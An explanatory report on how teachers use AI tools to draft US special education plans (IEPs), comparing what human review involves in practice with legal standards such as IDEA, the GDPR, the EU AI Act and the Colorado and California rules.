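# Human review of AI-drafted special education plans and other legally binding paperwork

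## How AI drafts a special education plan and where the human comes in

An individualized education program (IEP) is the written plan of goals, services and accommodations that a public school in the United States must provide for an eligible student with a disability. The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires the plan, which binds the school once it takes effect. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that about 8 million people aged 3 to 21 qualified for special education in 2024, nearly 13% more than in 2019.

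Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a special education plan in seconds, and a growing share of special education teachers use them for at least part of the work. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the AI system's output before it takes effect. Some people think review by a qualified teacher is enough. Others trust review only where schools design it, give it time and measure how well it works. A third group would keep AI out of some parts of the plan altogether. These views are hard to assess without knowing what the teacher does between opening the tool and meeting the parents.

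### What the plan contains

A plan begins with the student's present levels of academic achievement and functional performance ("present levels"), which describe what the student can do now, according to evaluations, classroom data and the people who know the child. It then sets measurable annual goals, which describe where the student should be in a year. *Using AI to Write Legally Defensible IEPs* (Bowers, 2026), a training for Illinois teachers, states that every goal must include the student, the timeframe, the conditions, the behavior in observable terms, and the criterion for mastery. For example, a reading goal might be that by next May, given an unfamiliar seventh-grade passage, the student will read aloud 110 words a minute with no more than five errors, on three weekly checks in a row.

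The services section commits the school to specific kinds and amounts of help, often in minutes per week. Accommodations, such as extra time on tests, change how a student works but not what the school expects the student to learn. The plan also sets out how the school will measure progress toward each goal and when it will report to the parents. These parts depend on one another. If the present levels leave out a difficulty with spelling, the plan will probably have no spelling goal, which would leave no obvious reason to schedule spelling instruction.

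By law, a team develops the plan together, including the parents, teachers, a school representative, specialists and sometimes the student. *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (Mian and Obinna, 2025), a report from a Georgetown University law lab, describes the work without AI as several days of consultations and evaluations. But one special education teacher does much of the typing. Elizabeth Bettini, a Boston University researcher interviewed in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025), has found that these teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management. She has also found that many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs.

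Once the plan takes effect, the school has to provide what it says. Staff turn the minutes of service into a timetable, and other teachers work from the accommodations list. The team reviews the plan every year, so a mistake that nobody notices at first can affect a child's schooling for most of that year.

### From the teacher's notes to the meeting

What teachers enter varies widely. Casey Celeste, the special education teacher in Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), gives ChatGPT everything she knows about a student, including reading level, recent assessment data, interests and frustrations, but leaves out the name and other identifying details. Bowers teaches a more structured method. The teacher opens a chatbot that her district has adapted to Illinois forms, starts with one section such as the present levels, describes the area in which the student qualifies,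 uploads the supporting data and asks for a summary of strengths and needs. At the other extreme, Mian and Obinna tried the public demonstrations of two commercial products, which turned a brief description of a student into a plan almost at once.

The tool returns text that looks finished, with paragraphs of present levels, goals in the standard form and a categorized list of accommodations. Edutopia's *Using AI to Save Time and Reduce the Workload When Writing IEPs* identifies the present levels, goals and student support plans as the sections where AI helps most. Celeste calls the results "professional". A language model writes by continuing text in ways that its training makes likely, and its only facts about this student come from what the teacher or a connected database has supplied. When information is missing, the model can still produce a fluent sentence about what is typical of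 students with the same diagnosis. That sentence will look as polished as the ones around it, which makes it hard to spot.

The teacher then edits the draft. In *Using AI to Transform IEP Writing*, Ranis (2026) describes a live demonstration he gave as a teacher at a conference. The AI draft included the claim that a student, "Steve", was interested in career exploration. The meeting notes did not support it, so Ranis deleted the phrase on the spot. The error was small, and he caught it in about as favorable a setting as a reviewer could have, with the notes at hand and an audience watching. The demonstration shows that unsupported claims get into drafts, but it provides little evidence of how often a tired teacher finds them. Ranis also tells teachers to request one section at a time, because requesting the whole document raises the risk of error and reduces their control, and to read every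 line before submitting.

Other teachers describe a similar final check. Paul Stone, a California special educator in NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), calls AI an "amazing time-saver" but says he still has to check it all. Bowers recommends an "80-20 approach", in which AI does the initial work and the teacher supplies the last 20% by adding context, corrections, and a personal touch. This split is easy to remember but doesn't help the teacher find errors, since a wrong number of service minutes can be in the 80% that the teacher wasn't planning to rewrite.

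For accommodations, Bowers's last steps are to cut the output down to a bulleted list that fits the district's IEP software, discuss it with the team, and paste it into the plan. The pasted text may not show that it came from AI. Blad reports that Olivia Coleman and Danielle Waterfield, who research AI in special education, advise teachers to tell parents and the rest of the team that they used AI, indicate which content it generated, and document their edits. But when the school district in Mesquite, Texas, introduced an AI tool for IEPs, it did not separately notify families, reasoning that the tool supports existing administrative work and does not change services. Parents can therefore read a draft at a meeting without knowing that it contains AI-generated text to check.

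### Three kinds of tool

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the easiest to access, but they have no built-in connection to a school's records. The teacher has to type or upload all the information about the student, and privacy rules push the teacher to leave out detail. Some teachers build their own chatbots. Blad describes one, trained on New York State guidance, that asks for a student's disability category, behaviors and strengths, then asks follow-up questions.

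Products made for schools add templates and forms to a language model, and a district can vet them and sign a contract covering student data. MagicSchool and Playground IEP are two of the best known. Mary Acebu, a colleague of Stone's, used a district-vetted tool to build chatbots loaded with state standards and assessments. She used to spend around 45 minutes writing three or four goals for a student, searching a binder for the right standard. Loading the standards helps the goals match the curriculum but adds no information about the child.

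Mesquite, a district of about 38,000 students, developed a different kind of tool with the software company Panorama Education. It pulls student data from several district platforms and can flag attendance trends or subjects in which a student is struggling. Matthew Morris, who directs special education there, told Peetz Stephens that the tool highlights fields a teacher may have forgotten instead of making up content for them, and that it does not dictate interventions. If it works as he describes, it removes one common source of invented text. But Amelia Vance, a student-privacy specialist, warned that a system connected to more student data could give too much weight to one piece of information and make false assumptions about a student.

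Mesquite's teachers report that preparing an IEP now takes about 45 minutes, down from as much as three hours. Teachers have to do any checking within those 45 minutes, unless the estimate leaves out some of the time they spend on it.

All of these tools should be compared with the paperwork that schools already had. Many teachers have long used software with drop-down menus of pre-written goals. Coleman has been reviewing 1,100 anonymized IEPs written before consumer AI, and she told Blad that she can often spot a group written by the same teacher because the language and objectives repeat.

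### How many teachers use AI for this

The most detailed national figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, report its online survey of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, which ran from June to August 2025. The sample included 275 licensed special education teachers. Of these, 57% said they had used AI in the 2024-25 school year to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans, against 39% of 378 a year earlier. (A Section 504 plan provides accommodations for a student with a disability who does not need specially designed instruction.) The teachers could report several uses:

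| Use of AI for an IEP or 504 plan, 2024-25 | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Any use | 57% |
| Identifying trends in progress, to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarizing a plan | 30% |
| Choosing specific accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative portion | 21% |
| Writing a plan in full | 15% |

The last figure was 8% the year before. Both increases are larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size, but CDT also changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether teachers had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" to help develop or inform IEPs. In 2025 it asked about "AI" in general and, for part of the sample, added 504 plans. Answers were similar with and without the 504 wording. The switch from generative AI to AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise, since "AI" could include older software, so the size of the rise is less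 certain than its direction. The sample included no elementary teachers.

NPR describes the 15%, roughly 41 teachers, as "relying entirely on AI to develop IEPs", and a reader could easily conclude that no human reviewed the plans. The answer they chose in CDT's survey was "To write an IEP and/or 504 plan in full". A teacher who had ChatGPT draft every section and then spent an hour correcting it could truthfully choose that answer, and so could a teacher who pasted the draft in unread. The survey's IEP results don't cover review, so they can't distinguish between these cases. In Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*, Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote CDT's separate report on AI and IEPs, said of the survey that many of the teachers who use AI may be using it only for the narrative or to brainstorm accommodations.

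Only 17% of all the teachers in the survey said they had received training that covered how to monitor and check AI systems. Among parents of a child with an IEP or 504 plan, 64% thought it was a good idea for AI to help teachers develop or inform these plans, and 63% of students with such a plan agreed. Peetz Stephens was still relying on the 2025 survey for national usage in October 2026, so the best available numbers describe a school year that ended well over a year earlier.

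### What the human in the loop is doing

Aboulafia told NPR that there must always be a "human in the loop". Few people in the field would disagree, partly because the phrase can refer to three different jobs.

A teacher can be the author of a plan that AI helps write. Celeste, for example, decides what is true of the student and what matters, and ChatGPT puts her notes into formal language. When she reads the result, she has a fair chance of noticing a claim she never made.

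When the AI tool writes most of the draft, the teacher edits it by comparing it with the evaluations, observations, data and meeting notes that the plan is supposed to reflect. A teacher who does not open these records can improve the prose and still miss every factual error.

The person can instead be a signatory, who approves a finished document. The signatory might be an administrator who has never met the student, or the teacher who wrote the notes, at the end of a week with four plans due. The same person can move between these jobs from one plan to the next, using the same software, and any of these jobs would satisfy a district policy that requires "human review."

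False statements and omissions are the errors that matter most for the comparison. A false statement is something in the draft that the source record contradicts or does not support, such as the claim that Steve is interested in career exploration. An omission is something in the source record that belongs in the plan but is missing from the draft. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to know what should have been in the draft, while a false statement is there to be questioned.

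Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes both harder to catch. In slides for teachers, Bowers warns of an extreme form called "cognitive surrender", in which a user adopts AI output as their own answer with minimal scrutiny. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a warning changes what teachers do.

### An invented student

Suppose a seventh-grader has dyslexia. His evaluation supports 90 minutes a week of specialized reading instruction and recommends speech-to-text software, because he explains his ideas far better aloud than on paper. Nobody has reported any sensory difficulty. His teacher enters a short description into an AI tool, which returns a draft that reads well but has four faults.

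The draft provides 60 minutes of weekly reading instruction, which misstates what the evaluation supports. Over a 36-week school year, the difference comes to 18 hours of teaching. A team could discuss the evidence and choose 60 minutes for its own reasons, but here nobody chose the number, and it looks ordinary in the draft.

The accommodations list includes extra time, audiobooks and a seat near the front, but not speech-to-text. The listed items are all plausible for a student with dyslexia, so the list looks complete and a reader has little reason to check for a missing one.

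The present levels also falsely describe him as sensitive to noise, and his parents would probably be the first to object. Mian and Obinna saw something similar in MagicSchool's output, which attributed sensory problems to students with autism even though their descriptions of the students mentioned none.

Finally, every goal has a target of 80% accuracy. Mian and Obinna found that figure in the vast majority of the plans they generated, and critics have long complained of it in plans that people write. It is the hardest of the four to classify, because 80% may be right for one of his goals and no single goal is obviously wrong. Someone would notice the problem only by reading the goals together and asking what in his data led to each number.

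If his teacher had worked as an author, she would have entered the 90 minutes and the speech-to-text herself, with a good chance of noticing that they had changed or disappeared. As an editor, she could catch both errors if she had the evaluation open beside the draft. As a signatory with only the draft, she would see a complete plan in good English, with a believable entry in every field.

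## What the law requires of the human reviewer

IDEA does not prohibit a teacher from drafting a plan with a chatbot, or prescribe how she must check the result. The Act's duties fall on the school and the IEP team, and they are the same whether the first draft came from a teacher, a drop-down menu or a language model.

Several other laws define what a person must do when software contributes to a decision. Legislators wrote them mainly for credit, hiring and public benefits, and they hardly apply to American public schools. They still help define meaningful review, in which the reviewer has and uses the information, competence, time and authority needed to change the result.

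### What IDEA requires of the team

The federal IDEA regulations define an IEP as a written statement that is "developed, reviewed, and revised in a meeting" (*Individualized Education Programs*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The team at that meeting must include the parents, at least one of the child's special education teachers, a regular education teacher if the child spends or may spend time in regular classes, and a school representative who knows the general curriculum and the district's resources.

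IDEA requires the IEP team to include someone who can interpret what the evaluation results mean for instruction. This is the closest IDEA comes to a competence requirement for reviewing a draft, and it applies to the team as a whole, so the person who checks the AI's text before the meeting need not be the person who understands the evaluation. Members can also miss the meeting if the parent and the school agree in writing, but a member whose own area is under discussion must first send written input.

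*Development, review, and revision of IEP*, in the eCFR, also requires the team to consider the child's strengths, the parents' concerns, the most recent evaluation, and the child's academic, developmental and functional needs. The team must consider some questions for every child, including whether the child needs assistive technology. For the invented seventh-grader with dyslexia, that question should lead the team to notice that the speech-to-text software is missing, but only if somebody actually asks it. A form can reduce the question to a checkbox, which a drafting tool can fill in without anyone on the team considering the question.

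The plan must also state the anticipated frequency, location and duration of services, so if the team doubts the draft's 60 minutes for his reading instruction, it cannot leave the figure out.

The school must tell parents about the meeting early enough for them to attend, agree on a time and place with them, and arrange an interpreter if they need one. It may meet without them only if it cannot persuade them to come, and then it must keep records of its calls, letters and visits. It must also give them a free copy of the plan.

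After the annual meeting, a parent and the school may agree to amend the plan in writing without another meeting. The school must tell the rest of the team about the changes, but can do so afterwards. If a teacher drafts such an amendment with AI, she and one parent may be the only people who read it before it takes effect.

IDEA also requires written notice when a school proposes to change a child's services. The notice must explain the proposal and describe the evaluations, records and reports on which the school relied. A careful notice would show a parent which of these documents, if any, the 60 minutes came from. But a teacher could list the right evaluation in the notice without checking the draft against it.

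None of these provisions mentions drafting software. A school therefore needs no special permission under IDEA to use an AI tool, and it is as responsible for the tool's errors as it would be for its staff's.

### A plan for this child

A draft can also fall short of the law without containing a false statement. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE–1* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court set the standard that a plan's content must meet. The parents of Endrew, a Colorado boy with autism, complained that his plans carried over much the same goals from year to year while his progress stalled. When the district offered a similar plan for fifth grade, they moved him to a private school, where his behavior improved within months, and asked the district to pay the tuition.

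The federal appeals court had ruled for the district because it held that a plan only had to offer a benefit that was "merely more than de minimis", or more than trivial. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test and held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to enable "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". For most children in regular classrooms, that means aiming for passing marks and promotion to the next grade. For a child who cannot reasonably expect to work at grade level, the program must still be "appropriately ambitious".

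Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an IEP "is not a form document" and that a team constructs it only after carefully considering the child's present achievement, disability and potential for growth. He used IDEA's rules on an IEP's content to interpret what the Act requires schools to provide, rejecting the district's argument that those rules were just a checklist. "The procedures are there for a reason," he wrote. This matters for AI drafts because a language model can complete such a checklist with almost no information about the child.

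The 80% target in every one of the seventh-grader's goals should worry a school after *Endrew F.*, but the standard still leaves schools a good deal of room. The Court declined to define appropriate progress for every case, and it told judges to ask whether a plan is reasonable, not whether it is ideal. It rejected the parents' broader claim that children with disabilities must have opportunities "substantially equal" to those of other children. It did not decide whether Endrew's own plan was good enough, but sent the case back to the lower court. A court might well uphold a plan with one default target if the plan otherwise fits the student.

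The opinion's discussion of deference bears most directly on human review. Judges give weight to a school's choices because school officials have applied their expertise and exercised judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that by the time a dispute reaches court, a judge may expect those officials to offer "a cogent and responsive explanation" for their decisions. If the seventh-grader's parents challenged the 60 minutes, a teacher who had weighed the evaluation could explain why she departed from it, but one who had merely left the number in place would have to find a reason afterwards. A judge might accept that reason if the plan looked sensible, but the usual ground for deferring to the school would be missing.

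CDT, the nonprofit behind the national survey of teachers, has applied the individualization requirement to AI, warning that a plan likely would not satisfy IDEA if an AI tool developed it from little information about the student and no teacher significantly reviewed and edited it, according to K-12 Dive. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, not a ruling, though it follows naturally from *Endrew F.* CDT's example is an easy case because both the input and the review are poor. The case is harder when a teacher gives the tool a full evaluation and then skims the result, because the plan may be well tailored to the child and still contain the wrong number of service minutes.

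### Drafts before the meeting

An AI tool makes it easy for a school to bring a complete plan to the meeting. IDEA case law forbids predetermination, in which a school settles the content of a plan before the parents have had a real chance to take part. Preparing a draft does not by itself break this rule.

In *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Tennessee and three other states, heard the case of a young boy with autism. His parents had paid for an intensive one-on-one teaching program based on applied behavior analysis. He was making impressive progress, and they asked the school system to fund the program. Staff praised his progress but refused, and one told the parents that "the powers that be" were not implementing such programs. After 27 days of testimony, an administrative law judge found that the school system had an unofficial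 policy of never providing the program.

A federal district court sided with the school system, partly because the parents had attended every meeting and argued forcefully. The Sixth Circuit reversed. It accepted that officials may form opinions and compile reports before a meeting, but said they must come with "suggestions and open minds, not a required course of action". The parents' attendance did not help the school system's case, because nothing they said could have changed the services on offer. The court held that the school system had denied the parents meaningful participation and their son the education that IDEA guarantees.

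The school system pointed out that the parents had contributed to the descriptions of Zachary's present performance and to his goals. The judges were not persuaded, because the system could not show that the parents' views had affected the services, which the judges called the "operative portions" of the plan. A teacher who projects an AI draft at a meeting could easily repeat that pattern by welcoming the parents' corrections to the paragraph about their son's hobbies but treating the service minutes as finished.

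The school system also suggested that, because it had invested in one teaching program, it could use that program exclusively. The Sixth Circuit said it could not do this without fully considering each child's needs. The same reasoning would apply to a district that loaded its drafting tool only with the interventions it had already bought, so that every draft proposed one of them. The team could lawfully start from such a draft, but refusing to consider anything else would be predetermination.

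The *Deal* rule remains in use. In *JA v. Royal Oak School District*, a case filed in 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted the rule's requirement that a school hold "not just an IEP meeting, but a *meaningful* IEP meeting". However, the Sixth Circuit excuses technical deviations from procedure and grants relief only where a violation caused substantive harm, for example by seriously limiting the parents' chance to take part.

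Predetermination law protects the parents' influence but not the accuracy of the draft. A team with open minds can still adopt a false statement that nobody noticed, and a team can break the law by refusing to discuss a draft that matches the evaluation line by line. Parents may use their influence to correct errors, but these judgments don't show how often they do.

### Guidance from education departments

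The U.S. Department of Education has come closer than IDEA to explicitly asking for a human in the loop. Its 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* made "Emphasize Humans-in-the-Loop" its first recommendation. The department's July 2025 letter on spending federal grants on AI lists "educator-led" use among its principles. Both documents concern AI in schools generally, and a teacher could follow either one whether they write, edit or sign a plan.

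Washington State's education department gives a more practical instruction, which it calls "Human-AI-Human". A person starts with a question, uses the AI tool, then reflects on the output, edits it and makes sure they understand it. For an IEP, this would rule out pasting in an unread draft, but it would not necessarily require the teacher to consult the evaluation again. These recommendations do not change what IDEA requires.

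### European and British rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

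European data protection regulators anticipated that a company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Under their guidelines on the article, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines include most of what later laws require, though they are not legislation themselves.

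The EU Court of Justice considered another possible way around the rule in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

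The same reasoning could apply to special education if a school adopts whatever service minutes a tool proposes, since the tool has then in substance made the decision, whoever signs. This extension is debatable because *SCHUFA* was about a numerical prediction, while an IEP is a long document that several people are supposed to work on. It also has no direct force in the United States, because the GDPR does not cover an American public school writing a plan for a local student. The GDPR would cover a school in Germany that drafted a similar plan, although real editing by a teacher should keep the plan from being "solely" automated.

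The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

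The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess what level of education a person will receive. A European tool that proposed weekly hours of support for a disabled student might count as high-risk. A tool that only tidied a teacher's notes probably would not, because the Act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks. The Act does not cover an American IEP unless someone uses the tool's output in the EU.

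These duties do not yet apply. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The amending law moves the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to education.

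Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. The Act does not list what else makes involvement meaningful. England's nearest equivalent of an IEP is the education, health and care plan, and a council that let software decide one would face this test. Because these plans rely on health data, stricter limits on fully automated decisions would also apply. The test does not apply to IEPs in American schools.

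### California and Colorado

Two American states have each written a definition of human involvement, and both sets of rules take effect on January 1, 2027. California's regulations concern automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business's technology falls outside that definition if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

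A signatory who reads only the draft would not meet the second requirement. But the regulations apply only to covered businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A public school district is not a business under California's privacy law, so the regulations don't cover its IEPs.

Older descriptions of Colorado's AI law are misleading because the state has since replaced it. The original, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive AI statute in the country and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It never took effect because the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the new law dropped, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the required risk management program and the annual impact assessment.

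The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review more fully than any of the other rules. Its "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it received and the main factors behind its output.

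This would be a demanding standard for the seventh-grader's draft. His teacher would have to read the "primary evidence", meaning his evaluation and other parts of the source record, as well as the plan. She would also have to know what the tool had received, which would alert her if nobody had uploaded the evaluation.

Colorado's schools are nevertheless unlikely to have to meet it when they draft IEPs. The Act covers education, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law does not consider state and local governments subject to it. The department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services.

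The statute also excludes tools used "solely" to summarize, organize or draft information for human review of administrative processing. A chatbot that turns a teacher's notes into formal prose seems to fit that exclusion. One that recommends accommodations or service minutes might not, since a recommendation can shape the decision. The exclusion is for drafts meant for human review, but it does not require that review to be "meaningful" as the statute defines that term.

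Even where the law applies, a person can request the full review only after a decision has gone against them, and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The department adopted its final rules on November 19, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules take into account the potential harm, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff in judging what is reasonable. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while litigation over the law continues.

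### The rules side by side

The table lists what each rule requires of the human reviewer. For the GDPR, it also includes the regulators' guidelines, because Article 22 itself mentions only human intervention.

| Rule | Information | Competence | Authority | Actual analysis | Evidence of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Evaluation, parents' concerns, child's needs | Someone on the team can interpret evaluations | Team develops the plan | Careful consideration of the child | Written notice of the basis for a proposal; an explanation if challenged |
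| GDPR Article 22 | All relevant data | Yes | Can change the decision | More than a token gesture | Record of the degree of human involvement |
| EU AI Act | System's capacities and limits | Competence and training | Can override the output | Must be able to interpret output and stay aware of automation bias | System logs |
| UK 2025 Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement | Not specified |
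| California | Output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output | Can change the decision | Must analyze the information | Not part of the test |
| Colorado | Primary evidence; tool's limits, inputs and main factors | Training | Can approve, modify or override | Must not default to the output | Compliance records for three years |

IDEA's requirements are strong on information and authority, but they concern making the plan and do not specifically address checking an AI draft. Colorado's definition directly addresses that check but does not bind the schools. None of the six sets a minimum time for the work.

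No rule in the table requires proof that reviewers catch errors. A school or company could keep every record on the list, showing that a trained person with full authority had opened the right documents. It still might not know its catch rate, the share of errors in a draft that its reviewers find and correct.

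## The view that review by a qualified teacher is enough

Many people who use or study AI in special education believe that review by a qualified teacher is enough, because the teacher knows the child, is responsible for the plan and can delete anything in the draft. Schools never measured how well teachers proofread the plans they typed themselves, so on this view schools don't need to know what share of errors teachers catch before letting them draft with AI.

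Supporters differ in how much they ask of the teacher. Leaders in the Mesquite district in Texas believe its tool keeps teachers in charge of decisions, according to Peetz Stephens. Supporters also often cite research by Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who ask more of the teacher. Their framework for teachers includes a checklist for finding bias in a draft, and Coleman told Blad that what AI produces "should not be your final draft". Even under these conditions, the teacher decides whether the plan is right.

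### What the teacher knows

A teacher knows things about a child that are never recorded in the paperwork. Mary Acebu, the California teacher who builds chatbots for her school, told NPR that "no two kids are the same". In her class some students work alone and others in pairs, some wear headphones, and some use speech-to-text. If a draft wrongly described one of them as sensitive to noise, she could probably reject the claim without opening the evaluation.

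The teacher also has to carry out the plan. A colleague once asked Waterfield how to give 20 students preferential seating in a class of 30. Someone comparing each plan with the student's evaluation might find nothing wrong, but the teacher would know that the room doesn't have enough good seats.

Much of the review can happen during drafting. Coleman recommends a "conversation" with the tool, in which the teacher asks for a change to a goal and explains why she wants it. James Basham, a professor of special education at the University of Kansas, thinks AI can help teachers personalize generic goals if they describe the student's skills and difficulties to it. A teacher who works this way has to form an opinion of each goal before she can ask for a better one, so her role is closer to writing the plan than to signing it.

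A bad plan also makes trouble for the teacher, who will have to explain it to the parents, teach from it for a year and report on its goals. She therefore has practical reasons to check the draft closely for errors, though they don't give her the time to do it. Ranis admits that AI can produce "plausible-sounding nonsense", but he expects good data, specific questions and professional judgment to deal with it.

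### Paperwork and the time it takes

Special education teachers lack time more than anything else. Education Week (2024) reports that some spend up to eight hours a week on behavior plans, progress reports and other documentation. Goldman, Taylor and colleagues write in *Using AI to Support Special Education Teacher Workload* that special education teachers report spending almost half their time on non-teaching tasks, especially in self-contained classrooms, which serve only students with disabilities.

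Paperwork is one reason special education teachers leave, and their departure leaves more of it for those who stay. NPR reports that 45 states had shortages of special education teachers in 2024-25. Government Technology's *AI for IEPs* cites a 2023 report by the nonprofit Teach Plus, in which former special educators in Illinois named IEP paperwork as one of the main reasons they had left.

In *AI Isn't the Real Threat to Special Education*, Fleming-Kendall (2026), a former school administrator who now works as an advocate in Ohio, argues that critics of AI drafting should instead blame "an overwhelmed system with impossible caseloads." She wants AI to free teachers for planning, problem-solving and work with families. Ranis adds that burnout is also a danger to students because it can leave classrooms without a qualified teacher.

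This makes the workload argument partly about safety. If a demanding review rule made the job unbearable, a student could lose the teacher the review depends on.

Teachers describe large time savings from AI. Casey Celeste, the teacher who gives ChatGPT her notes on each student, told Edutopia that a solid IEP could take four to six hours without AI, and that AI has cut this by more than half.

Mesquite's reported drop from up to three hours to about 45 minutes per plan exaggerates the typical saving, because it compares the longest earlier times with a later average. The headline of Peetz Stephens's article says that AI "halved" preparation time, which would fit an earlier average of about 90 minutes. The figures are also teachers' estimates, which the district passed on, and both the district and its vendor have an interest in a good result.

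Even that smaller saving would matter on a large caseload. A teacher who saved 45 minutes on each of 35 plans a year would gain about 26 hours. She could spend an extra 15 minutes checking each plan against the student's evaluation and still save more than 17 hours. So if the savings are real, workload is no reason to rush the checking.

Supporters expect teachers to spend the saved time with students. Waterfield and Coleman both argue that students with disabilities do better when they spend more time face to face with their teachers. Acebu says AI has given her more of that time, and cites King, who could not read at the start of seventh grade. He now reads confidently and goes to math class without extra support. His progress could have many causes, including very good teaching.

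Some of the saved time also came from outside school hours. Acebu used to reach her classroom at 6:30 in the morning and often went home after dark. She now arrives half an hour before her students and leaves just after the last bell. Celeste says that without AI she "would not have weekends". This free time benefits the teachers, and it may benefit their students if teachers are rested or stay in the job longer, but it doesn't add instruction time.

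AI is also only one way to reduce the load. Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University told Blad that schools should protect time for paperwork during the day and have office staff schedule meetings, contact parents and make copies. Ariana Aboulafia of CDT calls AI tools "a Band-Aid" for overworked teachers. A supporter could agree with both and still use the tool, because a teacher with plans due this month can't wait for her district to hire more staff.

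### Plans written without AI

Supporters also compare the AI draft with what it replaces. Parents have long complained about boilerplate plans, and Coleman told Blad that these were "concerns long before AI". Fleming-Kendall points out that nobody stops teachers from borrowing language from Google, Pinterest or Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace for classroom materials. On this view, it would be odd to trust a teacher to adapt a goal from a drop-down menu but not one from ChatGPT.

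Copying text between plans can cause serious errors. Stacy Hawthorne, chair-elect of the Consortium for School Networking, told Government Technology that her son's IEP once contained another boy's name several times. His teacher had more than 35 plans to write and had been copying and pasting between them.

Part of the problem is training. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which over half of special educators said they had not felt prepared to write an IEP independently when they finished training. Celeste, a teacher, took a college course on IEPs, but it covered only the basic requirements, and she didn't become comfortable with the work until her third year of teaching. Waterfield says that even experienced teachers can inherit plans that vary wildly from one student to the next.

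These accounts make it plausible that many plans were poor before AI, but they don't show how many contained errors. Coleman's review of older plans may eventually help, but the repetitive language she has noticed so far could be poorly tailored to the student without being factually wrong. For measured comparisons, supporters rely mainly on experiments with goals.

### Experiments with ChatGPT

Two randomized experiments found that ChatGPT helped teachers write better goals. In *Chatting With GPT*, Rakap randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to work with or without ChatGPT as they wrote goals for five children with autism. The ChatGPT group wrote higher-quality goals in significantly less time. The improvement in quality did not depend on whether the teachers had previous training in writing IEPs.

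*Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (Rakap and Balikci, 2024) describes a similar trial with 30 teachers. Both groups received written guidelines on SMART goals, a widely used formula for making goals specific and measurable. Only the ChatGPT group received a handout on using the tool.

Government Technology reports that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 and the 15 without it scored between 5.5 and 9.2. The two ranges barely overlap, although the groups were small and the handout may account for part of the difference. The control group's scores are also some evidence that the quality of goals teachers write without AI varies a good deal.

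The groups also differed in what they wrote about. Teachers with ChatGPT wrote a higher proportion of goals about communication, social skills, movement and the senses, and self-care, while the other teachers wrote proportionally more about early academic skills and behavior. Rakap and Balikci reported these differences as simple counts, so chance could explain some of them. If they were real, ChatGPT or its handout influenced which needs the teachers chose to address and how they worded the goals. Communication may well be a better priority for a preschooler with autism, but a teacher who thinks the tool only helps with wording would not expect it to affect that choice.

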